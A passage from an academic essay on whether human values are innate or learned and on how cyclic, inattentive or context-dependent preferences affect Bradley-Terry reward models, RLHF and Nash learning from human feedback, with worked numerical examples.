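Hume and Smith suggest a stronger reply: a feeling has authority if it survives correction, wherever it came from. The master's greater affection for his servant is natural, but he doesn't treat it as a judgement of merit. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert, 2015) describes modern versions of this idea. In some, what matters is whether a thing merits an attitude, not whether it causes one. In another, people use concepts such as "admirable" to regulate their feelings through reflection and argument. A debunking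 argument could be part of that reflection. Someone who learned that the desire for retribution evolved to deter rivals could ask whether it should still count when there is nobody to deter.

This reply needs an account of what makes a correction good. Iwasa (2013), in *On Three Defenses of Sentimentalism*, argues that moral sentiments alone cannot identify appropriate morals. If people correct one feeling by consulting another, evolution may have shaped that one too, and if they consult something other than feeling, sentiment isn't the only authority. Designers of a value learner have to decide how much correction to ask for before they record a judgement. A contractor who clicks quickly through comparisons may do very little.

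## The view that values are learned and could have been otherwise

People who hold that values are learned usually accept that humans are born with drives and feelings, but deny that these determine what someone will come to value. Anger may be innate, for example, but a duellist and a driver stuck in traffic have learned to be angry about very different things. On this view, most of morality works the same way, and the same child, brought up elsewhere, could have become an adult with different values.

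### Impulse, habit and custom

The philosopher John Dewey defended this view in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He used "habit" broadly, for any acquired way of acting, feeling or judging, and "custom" for the habits a group shares. Impulses come before habits in a person's life, since a newborn cries before learning anything. But a baby depends on adults who already have habits, and their responses give its impulses a meaning. Dewey thought a burst of anger by itself means no more than wind blowing over a puddle. Depending on how other people respond, it can become sulking, revenge or indignation at an injustice.

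He made a similar argument about war. Rivalry, vanity, greed and fear help make people fight, but it takes particular political and economic institutions to organise these impulses into war. Other institutions could direct them elsewhere.

A nativist can reply that the possibilities are still limited. People may turn anger into revenge or indignation, but nobody turns it into gratitude. Dewey gives good reasons to think that one impulse can lead to many values, but they don't establish how many.

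### Morality as a by-product

In *Is Morality Innate?* (2008), the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that people need no specifically moral faculties to become moral. They can rely on emotions, memory, an ability to follow rules and some ability to take another person's perspective, all of which have other uses. When a girl hits her brother, her parents may shout, withdraw their affection or point to his tears. She feels afraid or sad, and comes to associate the feeling with hitting. Later, the thought of hitting him makes her feel bad. Prinz regards guilt as a kind of sadness that people learn to feel about harm they cause. A child's culture determines which actions she learns to feel bad about in this way.

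Nativists point out that all known societies restrict violence. Prinz replies that societies differ widely about whom one may harm, as slavery and headhunting show. He also argues that a society without any such restriction would soon collapse, so the rules could be universal without being innate. Nativists also point out that young children tend to think hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but that a teacher can change a dress code. But parents react differently to the two kinds of offence, so children could learn this distinction too.

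Prinz can accept that children innately prefer praise to scolding. The girl needs this preference to learn from her parents' disapproval. He denies that evolution also gave her a rule about hitting.

### What would count as evidence

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that language, imitation and the ability to understand other minds are "cognitive gadgets", skills that children build through social interaction from older parts they inherit genetically. In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), she asked whether moral thinking is another culturally inherited skill, and concluded that she couldn't tell from the existing research.

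One reason is that researchers often confuse learning *about* other people with learning *from* them. A child has to see faces to become good at recognising them, but the people she sees don't need to be good at it themselves. She can't learn to read aloud, however, from people who are all illiterate. Of these two skills, she inherits only reading from others. So the evidence for cultural inheritance would be that a child's values resemble those of the people around her, and that she holds them *because* those people do.

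A Hindu child who learns to bow to elders might learn from adults who explain that bowing expresses respect, or might work out the pattern alone by watching who bows to whom. In the second case, the child would conclude that bowing expresses respect even if the adults were bowing only out of convention.

People can learn from others without being deliberately taught. Heyes cites a study in which parents and children talked about a picture book. Parents were equally likely to say that children should help members of their own group and members of another group, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserved help. The parents probably didn't notice this hint, but it might help explain why four-year-olds express a stronger duty towards their own group.

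Heyes thinks that calling a moral ability innate requires evidence that it varies with genetic differences and not with experience, or that a child's surroundings contain too little information to learn it from. She doesn't think early appearance is enough, because infants learn quickly. In a famous 2007 experiment, infants aged six to ten months watched one shape help another up a hill and a third push it down, and they tended to reach for the helper. But the helped shape also bounced at the top, and the infants may simply have liked the bouncing. Only 37% of experiments by other researchers found the same preference.

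Heyes similarly questions whether people innately catch each other's emotions, as Hume's account of sympathy might suggest. Newborns cry more when they hear recordings of their own cries than when they hear another newborn, which is hard to explain if the response evolved as concern for others. They may have learned to associate the sound of crying with their own distress. In another experiment, adults smiled while seeing someone grimace, or grimaced while seeing someone smile, just 16 times. Afterwards they were more likely than other people to smile at a grimace and grimace at a smile.

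These findings weaken some of the best-known evidence for moral nativism, but they don't show that morality is a gadget. Heyes chose which studies to criticise, and acknowledges that she could be accused of cherry-picking. She thinks that to settle the question, researchers need to spend much more time recording what children see and hear at home and at school.

### A child who learns how much other people count

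The claim that children learn values from others doesn't explain how they do it. A girl may see her mother help an uncle and a neighbour, and from this form views about how to treat people she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed a mathematical model of how this could happen.

In their model, a person chooses between actions according to this utility:

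U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ α_j × welfare of person j

Here γ measures how much the person cares about others in general, and α_j measures how much they care about person j. α_j starts as the sum of the weights of all the principles that cover j, and personal feelings can raise or lower it. The model has six principles, which give weight to oneself, family, members of one's group, everyone, particular people with whom one cooperates, and members of a wider cooperative community. People choose with Boltzmann randomness, as in most preference learning.

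Suppose the girl is trying to infer her mother's weights and is considering two possibilities. A family-first mother puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.4 on family and 0.1 on everyone. An impartial mother puts 0.5 on herself, 0.1 on family and 0.4 on everyone. The mother can give 10 units of welfare to her brother or 15 to a stranger, without losing any herself. The family and everyone principles both cover her brother, so α is 0.5 for him in either case. Only the everyone principle covers the stranger, so α for the stranger is 0.1 if the mother is family-first and 0.4 if she is impartial.

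With γ at 0.5, helping the brother is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 to either mother. Helping the stranger is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 15 = 0.75 to the family-first mother and 0.5 × 0.4 × 15 = 3 to the impartial one. If β is 1, the family-first mother helps her brother 85% of the time and the impartial mother helps hers 38% of the time. Each time the girl sees her mother choose the brother, the odds that her mother puts family first rise by a factor of about 2.3. Four such choices raise the odds about 26-fold.

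The girl also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so she can use what she learns about her mother to infer her aunt's weights. This lets her learn from few examples, but it also means she learns most about the people she sees most. In a simulated society of 20 people, learners quickly worked out the values of their families and their own group but stayed very uncertain about the other group's values.

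Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two processes by which she then settles on her own weights. In external alignment, she moves her weights towards those of the people she values, in effect averaging them in proportion to how much she values each person. Suppose her mother's weight on everyone is 0.1, her teacher's is 0.4, and she values her mother three times as much as her teacher. Her own weight becomes (3 × 0.1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.175. If her mother had been as impartial as her teacher, it would have been 0.4.

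The second process, internal alignment, can explain how a society comes to hold values that nobody in it held before, which averaging can't. If the girl befriends someone outside her group, she values that person more than her principles imply, so she changes the weights on her principles to reduce the mismatch. The only principle that covers her friend may be the one about everyone, and raising its weight makes her value all strangers more. The researchers compare this to Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with.

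In their simulations of a society that began with narrow loyalties, a quarter of each generation formed one new attachment. When the attachments were random, concern for everyone became dominant after three generations. When people mostly became attached to those they already met often, this took about ten. With internal alignment switched off, values hardly changed. When the society started out impartial, new attachments within groups didn't narrow people's concern, which the researchers call a "moral ratchet". But that simulation included only positive attachments. In another, hatred of one person was enough to narrow a learner's concern.

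The model shows that people with the same learning process can acquire different values, but all of its results come from simulations, so it doesn't show that children learn this way. Heyes also objects that external alignment mixes learning from people with learning about them, and that the model omits explicit moral instruction because of a study of two children.

The girl is herself doing inverse reinforcement learning, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her. She can infer her mother's weights only because the model assumes she already knows how people choose and who belongs to which family and group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that some of this knowledge may be innate, and they treat an inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as part of a universal human core.

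### How simple rewards could become values

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, assumes much less. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, illustrates it with a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates the brain's reward system, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and over time they form a "shard", a motive that particular contexts trigger.

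As the person learns more about the world, the shard can favour plans with more distant results. For example, someone might help a friend move house even though there are few smiles while they carry boxes. Several shards can be active at once, each favouring different plans, and what the person does depends on their relative strength. On this theory, people's values are these motives. Rewards helped create them, but people can act on them without pursuing reward.

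Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution couldn't have installed such values directly. He compares the genome to a developer who wants an AI system to value trees. The trained system may well have a concept of a tree, but before training the developer can't know where in the network it will be, so they can't write code that detects it. In the same way, genes can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death or about cheating on a partner, because nobody has a concept of death until they learn it.

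Turner argues that concepts don't form in the same places reliably enough for a circuit to be wired to the right location in advance. The brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so if caring about others depended on a circuit at a fixed location, they should lack an important part of it, but they care about other people too. His personal estimate of the probability that the genome has access to several interesting mental events was initially under 4%, rose to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later fell to 3%.

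### Snakes, sex and imprinting

Turner's argument makes an exception for anything the senses detect directly, because the nerves from the eyes and skin are in predictable places. He gives the example of an innate circuit that responds to cute faces and triggers reward. The exception may also cover apparent counterexamples such as fear of snakes, sexual attraction and a young bird's attachment to its mother.

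This exception covers the fear of snakes fairly well. In a discussion of Turner's essay, one reader described research suggesting that snake-like shapes draw extra visual attention. Noticing snakes more often gives people more chances to learn to fear them.

Sexual attraction is harder to explain, since it isn't a response to one simple shape. Another reader suggested that evolution used much older systems that regulate the body. Hormones and other bodily signals reach the brain by fixed routes, and the brain learns which people and situations go with them. Turner agreed that evolution probably had such systems to build on, and said this made him less sure which innate circuits count as simple. He doubted that bodily signals would do much to explain love for family, but thought genes could influence that love more easily anyway, because relatives are usually nearby.

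Imprinting works similarly. A newly hatched bird needs only a rough cue, such as a large moving object, to pick out its mother, because at that moment the object is nearly always her. It then learns what she looks like. Pope and Turner accept that genes can guide learning through cues like this.

Their replies preserve the claim that genes can't point directly to a learned concept, but make it less important. If a simple cue leads nearly everyone to love their children, that value is about as predictable as one that evolution installed directly. Most people do come to care about food, family and friends. So shard theory can explain how people come to have different values, but the inaccessibility argument doesn't show how different those values can be.

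Counting genes has the same limitation. A reader replying to *The heritability of human values* estimates that the innate reward system might take thousands of lines of code to describe, and an adult's desires millions or billions. The reader also notes that humans have about 25,000 genes but perhaps 100 trillion connections between brain cells. This is good evidence that most of the detail in people's desires is learned, but a short set of rules can still severely restrict the result, as the rules of chess do. The essay itself, by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, objects to shard theory on the ground that differences in people's values are partly heritable.

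### A nature built for acquiring culture

Shard theory concentrates on what happens after a reward. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) objects that the theory neglects top-down influences, such as the effect of beliefs on what people value. Children learn that something is good from other people telling them as well as from experience.

The idea that values are learned and could have been otherwise is central to the philosopher Peter Carruthers's middle position in *Innateness in Mind*. He thinks humans have a rich innate nature, but that much of it consists of capacities for acquiring culture. People tend to copy the majority and those with high status. They also seem to have an innate capacity to learn a group's norms, care about them for their own sake and punish those who break them. In the small communities where humans evolved, anyone who only pretended to share the group's values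 risked exposure, so people did better by adopting them sincerely. Norms can therefore spread and last whatever their content, even harmful ones such as child sacrifice.

Carruthers also accepts that some likes and dislikes are innate, but he warns against assuming that they can't be changed. Children innately dislike bitter tastes, but if adults first serve them broccoli dipped in sugar, they can eventually learn to enjoy it plain.

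To explain how people take on a culture's values so quickly, he proposes that believing something is good makes it feel better. For example, people enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive. In one experiment, children changed their attitudes toward two invented groups when told that Squarefaces were good and Thinfaces were bad, but not when the groups were repeatedly paired with pleasant or unpleasant things.

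People also learn values from their own choices. After choosing between two options they had rated equally, they like the chosen one more or the rejected one less. This happens even when they choose blindly. Carruthers suggests that people see themselves choose something, conclude that they prefer it, and then come to like it more. He notes that nobody has tested this explanation.

Carruthers and Heyes disagree about how much of this equipment is innate. Carruthers treats early appearance, together with universality and a plausible evolutionary purpose, as evidence of innateness, while Heyes thinks researchers have too often ignored what infants could have learned. The disagreement matters less for the origin of particular values, because what people end up valuing depends a great deal on whom they copy, whether they are born with a tendency to copy high-status people or learn it in infancy.

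### Consequences for preference learning

If this view is right, a dataset of comparisons records one outcome of a long process of learning. The 40 contractors who supplied OpenAI's comparisons had learned their values from particular families and communities. Other people with the same innate drives might have given different answers, so facts about human nature can't substitute for asking them.

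The snapshot also doesn't show what would change her mind. Two women might both put a weight of 0.4 on strangers, one because her mother did and the other because she befriended a stranger. Their comparisons could be identical today, but the experiences that would lead one to reconsider might differ from those that would lead the other to. To predict what would change their minds, a learner would need a model of how people acquire values as well as a record of the values they have.

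Under shard theory, a comparison reveals only the motives it triggers. A contractor who is generous when he sees someone in distress may show little of that generosity while comparing two paragraphs on a screen. Given the choice effect, the comparison itself may also alter what he values, in which case the learning system would be changing what it is supposed to measure.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that AI systems could learn values as their simulated children do, by starting with abstract principles and inferring how much weight each person gives them. In a town of 1,000 people, learning how each person feels about every other person would take 999,000 numbers, while learning six weights per person would take only 6,000. The weights would also apply immediately to a newcomer. But the principles have to be the right ones. The researchers acknowledge that theirs leave out merit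 and effort, so a system that used them would misdescribe somebody who thinks people should get what they have earned.

Learned values can still be stable. Nobody is born speaking Portuguese, but a woman who grew up speaking it will probably still speak it at 60. Dewey thought that customs are harder to change than instincts, which training can redirect. Some of the experimental evidence that Carruthers reviews also suggests learned values last. In one study, people formed an attitude towards a fictional group after reading a single short story, and that attitude survived many rounds of training designed to reverse it. In another, making a choice changed what people liked, and the effect was still detectable three years later.

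Learned values are no harder to measure than innate ones, because the Bradley-Terry calculation is the same for both. A man who learned to like broccoli as a boy may choose it over carrots as reliably as he chooses sweet fruit over sour.

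## Whether inconsistent preferences can fit one reward function

Suppose a man chooses broccoli over carrots, carrots over peas, and peas over broccoli. No reward function can reproduce these choices, because it would have to rate broccoli both above and below peas. Preferences without such a cycle are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A group can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent, and so can one consistent person over the course of a week, so a cycle in a dataset doesn't prove that people's values are incoherent.

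### Three consistent annotators

Three annotators rank the same three responses. Ana prefers A to B to C, Ben prefers B to C to A, and Cleo prefers C to A to B. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each response loses to another by two votes to one, although no annotator's ranking contains a cycle. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about the problem in 1785.

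Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, a reward function can give the majority's choice the higher number in every pair if and only if there are no such cycles.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three annotators' votes gives all three responses the same reward, because each response wins half of its votes. A developer who saw only the rewards might conclude that the annotators had no preferences, even though each annotator had a strict ranking.

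### Cycles within one person

One person can produce the same pattern. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student called Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. Over 30 choices between each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and her Monday, Wednesday and Friday classes are in three different buildings. Her rankings on the three days match Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's.

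A simple test shows whether changing rankings could explain someone's choices. Any single ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a person always follows some ranking, and the pair on offer doesn't affect which one, the percentages of the time their choices match each statement must add up to between 100% and 200%. For Jim's adviser, each percentage is two-thirds, so the total is exactly 200%.

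Another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. Most of his choices on each pair fit the ranking A over B over C, so he looks more consistent, but his percentages add up to 210%, which no mixture of rankings can produce. He may still have a single fixed ranking and make occasional slips.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences, a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky used five lotteries. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before and had a probability of winning that was 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. He expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 and take the larger prize, but to take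 the better chance when the difference was large.

Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each compared every pair of lotteries 20 times over five weekly sessions, playing for real money. One student took the larger prize between 75% and 85% of the time when the lotteries were next to each other in the series, but chose the $5.00 lottery over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Tversky concluded that five of the eight students had violated transitivity.

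His test counted a lottery as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time, and by that standard Jim's adviser is irrational too. The test also contained a statistical error, and when two other researchers corrected it in 1985, only one of the eight students still had a significant cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether changing but transitive rankings could explain the choices, and found that such rankings could explain those of at least six of the eight students. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people. The percentages broke the limits in 12 of these datasets, but the violations were statistically significant in only four, about as many as chance would produce.

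This removes most of the support for the claim that people commonly have cyclic preferences, but a model that allows any mixture of rankings can fit so many patterns that a good fit is weak evidence that people are transitive. The model also doesn't fit everyone. The student described above chose the first lottery over the third 70% of the time, the third over the fifth 60% of the time, and the fifth over the first 85% of the time, a total of 215%. A 2014 analysis found strong evidence against changing transitive rankings for three of the eight students, including this one. Ranyard and colleagues report that earlier analyses of four replications found equally strong evidence for about a quarter of the participants.

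Ranyard and colleagues say that several studies have replicated Tversky's basic finding, but *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent attempts did not reproduce it. The most reasonable conclusion is that a minority of people have cyclic preferences between lotteries designed to provoke them. This is at most weak evidence that ordinary judgements about AI responses are cyclic.

### The condition for a Bradley-Terry reward

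Even without a majority cycle, the Bradley-Terry model may not fit, because it predicts how often people choose each response as well as which one they choose more often. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that the model fits if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

It is easy to see why the condition is necessary. If each log-odds is a difference between two rewards, then going from A to B to C and back to A gives

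(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The condition is also sufficient, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses. We can set one response's reward to zero and find any other's by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from the first response to that one. Every chain between the same two responses gives the same total, because two chains with different totals would form a loop that doesn't add up to zero, which the condition rules out.

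Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C. People then choose A over B 52.5% of the time, B over C 62.2% and A over C 52.5%. The majority choice in each pair agrees with the ranking A, B, C. But no Bradley-Terry rewards fit these preferences exactly, because the log-odds for A over C would have to be the sum of the other two, 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

Developers can fit the model anyway. When choices are close to even, the result is close to a least-squares fit. If the developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, this fit gives each response the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses:

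- A: (0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.07
- B: (−0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.13
- C: (−0.1 − 0.5)/3 = −0.20

Most people prefer A to B, but B comes first because it beats C so easily. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model always ranks responses by their share of wins, and B wins 54.9% of its comparisons while A wins 52.5%, so the approximation doesn't cause this order. Although the gap is small, a language model that started out equally likely to give A or B would end up giving B 66% of the time with a penalty strength λ of 0.1.

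The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If they collected no comparisons between B and C, the fitted reward function would rank A first, with B and C tied, even though nobody's opinions had changed.

The table compares these cases with one that fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| Case | A over B | B over C | C over A | Majority cycle? | Could changing rankings explain it? | Sum of log-odds |
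|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 67% | Yes | Yes | 2.08 |
| The other adviser | 90% | 90% | 30% | No | No | 3.55 |
| Reversed fit | 52.5% | 62.2% | 47.5% | No | Yes | 0.50 |
| Exact fit | 67% | 67% | 20% | No | Yes | 0 |

A dataset can therefore fail the Bradley-Terry condition when everyone's preferences are transitive and there is no majority cycle.

### Limited attention

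People may produce the reversed fit simply because some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing models this as follows:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

R is the reward that an annotator would assign after considering everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier β measures how much the difference in R affects their choice. It works like the reliability parameter in Boltzmann rationality, except that it can change from one comparison to the next. The default η is a pull towards one response for some other reason, such as its length or position. Xing takes the idea from an economic theory in which people seek information only when it seems worth the effort. That theory motivates the formula but doesn't prove that annotators follow it.

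In the reversed fit, the true rewards could be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A might be a technical answer, and B and C short answers, with an obvious mistake in C. Annotators easily see that B is better than C, so β is 0.5 for that pair. Comparing A with either of them requires checking the technical details, so β is only 0.1 for A and B and 0.05 for A and C. With no defaults, these numbers give exactly the log-odds above. If β were the same for every pair, the Bradley-Terry model would recover the rewards, apart from their scale.

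When annotators split almost evenly between two responses, the responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few annotators notice. The Bradley-Terry model fits a small difference in reward in both cases. This matters most for fluent answers with subtle errors, where a reward model could learn to penalize the errors only slightly.

Making up for annotators' inattention can take many more labels. Xing derives a lower limit on the number needed to decide which of two responses is better. For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 325 labels for A and B but only 14 for B and C, though the difference in reward is the same. The limit for A and B would also be 14 if annotators attended to them as closely as they attend to B and C.

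Comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, because each pair gives one number and the formula has three unknowns. Suppose someone claims that B is better than A by 1, with β at 0.1. The formula predicts log-odds of −0.1 for A over B, and adding a default of 0.2 towards A gives the observed 0.1, so the claim fits exactly. Suitable defaults can make any set of rewards fit in this way, much as a suitable planner can reconcile any reward function with any behaviour.

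If we could rule out defaults, we would know that each majority favours the better response, though not how much better it is, because a multiplier that is never negative can't reverse a preference. For the same reason, uneven attention alone can't produce a majority cycle. A cycle requires defaults, or rewards that vary between people or occasions.

Xing suggests recording how long annotators take. In an existing experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. But the difference in that task was always visible. An annotator who misses a subtle factual error may answer quickly and confidently, so response times might not reveal differences between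 texts that annotators overlook.

To look for cycles in real feedback, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. The average was 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley-Terry model was exactly right, so that any misfit came from chance. Fewer than 1% of the simulations had a misfit as large as the real one.

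This is good evidence that no single set of scores fits these votes exactly, though one comes close. Ties made up 31% of the original votes, and when Xing counted them as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. No individual loop of three models stood out either. The votes also combine many people and many prompts. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, and some pairs were compared on more coding questions than others, the log-odds could fail to add up even if every voter paid full attention. The misfit is compatible with limited attention but doesn't show that limited attention caused it.

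### How likely group cycles are

Liu and colleagues prove that, if at least three annotators each rank every response, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, each with an independent 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%.

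The assumption that all rankings are equally likely is unrealistic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It implies that the population is evenly split on every pair of answers, even when one is helpful and the other is gibberish. Under this assumption, a cycle among three annotators is due to chance in which annotators were selected.

Their more general version gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. This allows some responses to be more popular than others. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B is then A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The population as a whole therefore fits a reward function perfectly, which weakens the conclusion.

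If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, people prefer A to B 67% of the time, B to C 67% of the time and A to C 80% of the time, as in the last row of the table. Three randomly chosen annotators still produce a majority cycle about 2.5% of the time, but with thousands of annotators the chance would be practically zero. The cycles in the theorem arise because the number of annotators stays fixed while the number of responses grows.

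So the theorem shows that a small panel's majorities will probably contain a cycle somewhere, but it doesn't show that a population's values do. It also counts a single cycle as a failure, even though 300 responses form about 4.5 million groups of three. Liu and colleagues leave for further work the question of how badly the best reward function would then misrepresent people. Large groups could have cyclic majorities too, if their members held Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings in equal numbers. How often that happens depends on how people actually disagree, so it can't be worked out by assuming random rankings.

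### Looking for a policy that no rival beats

Developers can avoid fitting cyclic preferences to a reward function by not using one. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, a neural network estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. It makes a separate estimate for each pair, so the estimates need not be transitive. Two language models are then trained against each other, each to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which a policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

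For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, this policy ties when it gives A, wins a third of the votes when it gives B and two-thirds when it gives C, so it averages half the votes. The method also corrects the reversed fit. In that case A beats both B and C, so the policy always gives A.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning settles on a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. They also prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses. They conclude that Nash learning preserves minority preferences better than RLHF does.

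That conclusion relies on the same random rankings as before. If the weights are unequal and the panel is large enough to reflect the population, the response with the highest weight beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning and RLHF both select that response in this case. These results also concern ideal solutions, so they don't show how a language model trained by either method would behave. In practice, developers stop training before the model reaches the ideal.

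A mixed policy does not necessarily treat people fairly either. Suppose 40% of people share Ana's ranking, 35% share Ben's and 25% share Cleo's. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. The only policy that no rival can beat gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. It gives Ben's favourite less often than Cleo's, even though Ben's group is larger.

In another example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators prefer A to B to C, and three prefer C to A to B. Nash learning always gives C, which beats each rival by three votes to two. RLHF gives A, which has the best average rank. Liu and colleagues prefer C because a majority favours it over every alternative. But two of the five annotators put C last, while everyone puts A first or second. The choice between A and C depends on whether a narrow majority should outweigh a broadly acceptable compromise, which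 no method of fitting the votes can settle.

Nash learning also takes people's choices at face value. If annotators prefer a longer answer only because it is longer, the policy will give long answers. If the policy learned from Jim's adviser without information about where she was teaching, it would send her to each of the three places a third of the time. A system that had her timetable could always send her to the nearest one.

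### Error, conflict or a gap in someone's values

To find out what a cycle means, developers have to keep each annotator's answers separate and have the same people compare all the pairs. If each person's ranking is transitive and stable, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the cycle comes from disagreement between people. More labels would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Developers have to choose a rule for weighing people's preferences against one another, or give different people different responses.

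The cycle may be a mistake if it occurs within one person's preferences. An annotator might choose C over A after skimming both, then change her mind when someone points out a false claim in C. If the cycle disappears and she stands by her new answer, we can reasonably treat the old one as an error. This test depends on her agreeing that she was wrong. The student who kept choosing one bet while putting a higher price on another saw that this could cost him money, yet he still thought both answers were right. Calling his answers a mistake requires a premise about rationality that he didn't accept.

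A cycle can also arise because the person has no ranking to report. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that Tversky's students had to choose a lottery every time and couldn't say that they were indifferent or had no preference. If someone picks at random in each pairwise comparison of three options, their majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations are cycles. Repeating each comparison more often doesn't lower that chance.

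But a gap in someone's values is different from indifference. Suppose the person who must either stay in a poor democracy or move to a secure country with no political freedom is offered an extra $1,000 to move. If she had thought the two options equally good, she should now prefer moving. If she still can't rank them, she has no exact exchange rate between freedom and security for a learner to find. When forced to answer, she might choose moving over staying, staying over moving with the $1,000, and moving with the $1,000 over moving without it. Only the last choice reflects a settled preference. A reward function fitted to all three would also assign a value to her freedom, and that value would depend on how she happened to answer the other two.

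## Which effects of context belong to a person's values

Jim's adviser makes different choices when her timetable changes, even though her values stay the same. Context can also change a choice without giving any reason for the change, as when an annotator favours whichever response appears on the left. A learner that acts on people's choices should follow changes like the adviser's and ignore those like the annotator's, but it can't distinguish them if the dataset doesn't record the context.

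### Declining the last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) described a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing. She would like the apple but politely takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken this one. Her choice between this apple and nothing therefore depends on an option she doesn't take.

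This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, which says that someone who picks an option from a large menu should still pick it from a smaller menu that contains it. A reward function that gives one number to taking an apple and another to taking nothing can't reproduce both choices. But her choices make sense once we know that she minds taking the last apple. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

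One reply is that the options need a fuller description. If an apple is worth 2 to her, the embarrassment of taking the last one is worth −3, and taking nothing is worth 0, then the last apple is worth −1 and an apple from a fuller basket is worth 2. A reward function can then fit both choices. But someone has to decide which details belong in the description, and that takes the kind of outside knowledge that Sen said was necessary. If every detail counted, "the response on the left" and "the same response on the right" would be different options, and nobody's choices could be inconsistent.

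Context can also change what a value requires. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates a value's "grounding", which scores how well an action serves the value in a given setting, from the weight a person gives the value. Imagine a driver who weighs speed and safety equally. The motorway scores 1 for speed, and its safety score is 0.8 on a dry day and 0.2 on ice. A slower road scores 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for safety in any weather, an average of 0.7. The motorway averages 0.9 when it is dry and 0.6 when it is icy, so she takes the slower road only on icy days. A learner that ignored the ice would conclude from this switch that she cares more about safety in winter, although her weights haven't changed.

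The distinction is useful, but the method needs a list of the relevant values in advance. The researchers also tested it only on simulated firefighters and drivers, so we don't yet know whether it can draw that distinction in real people.

### Two prices for one mug

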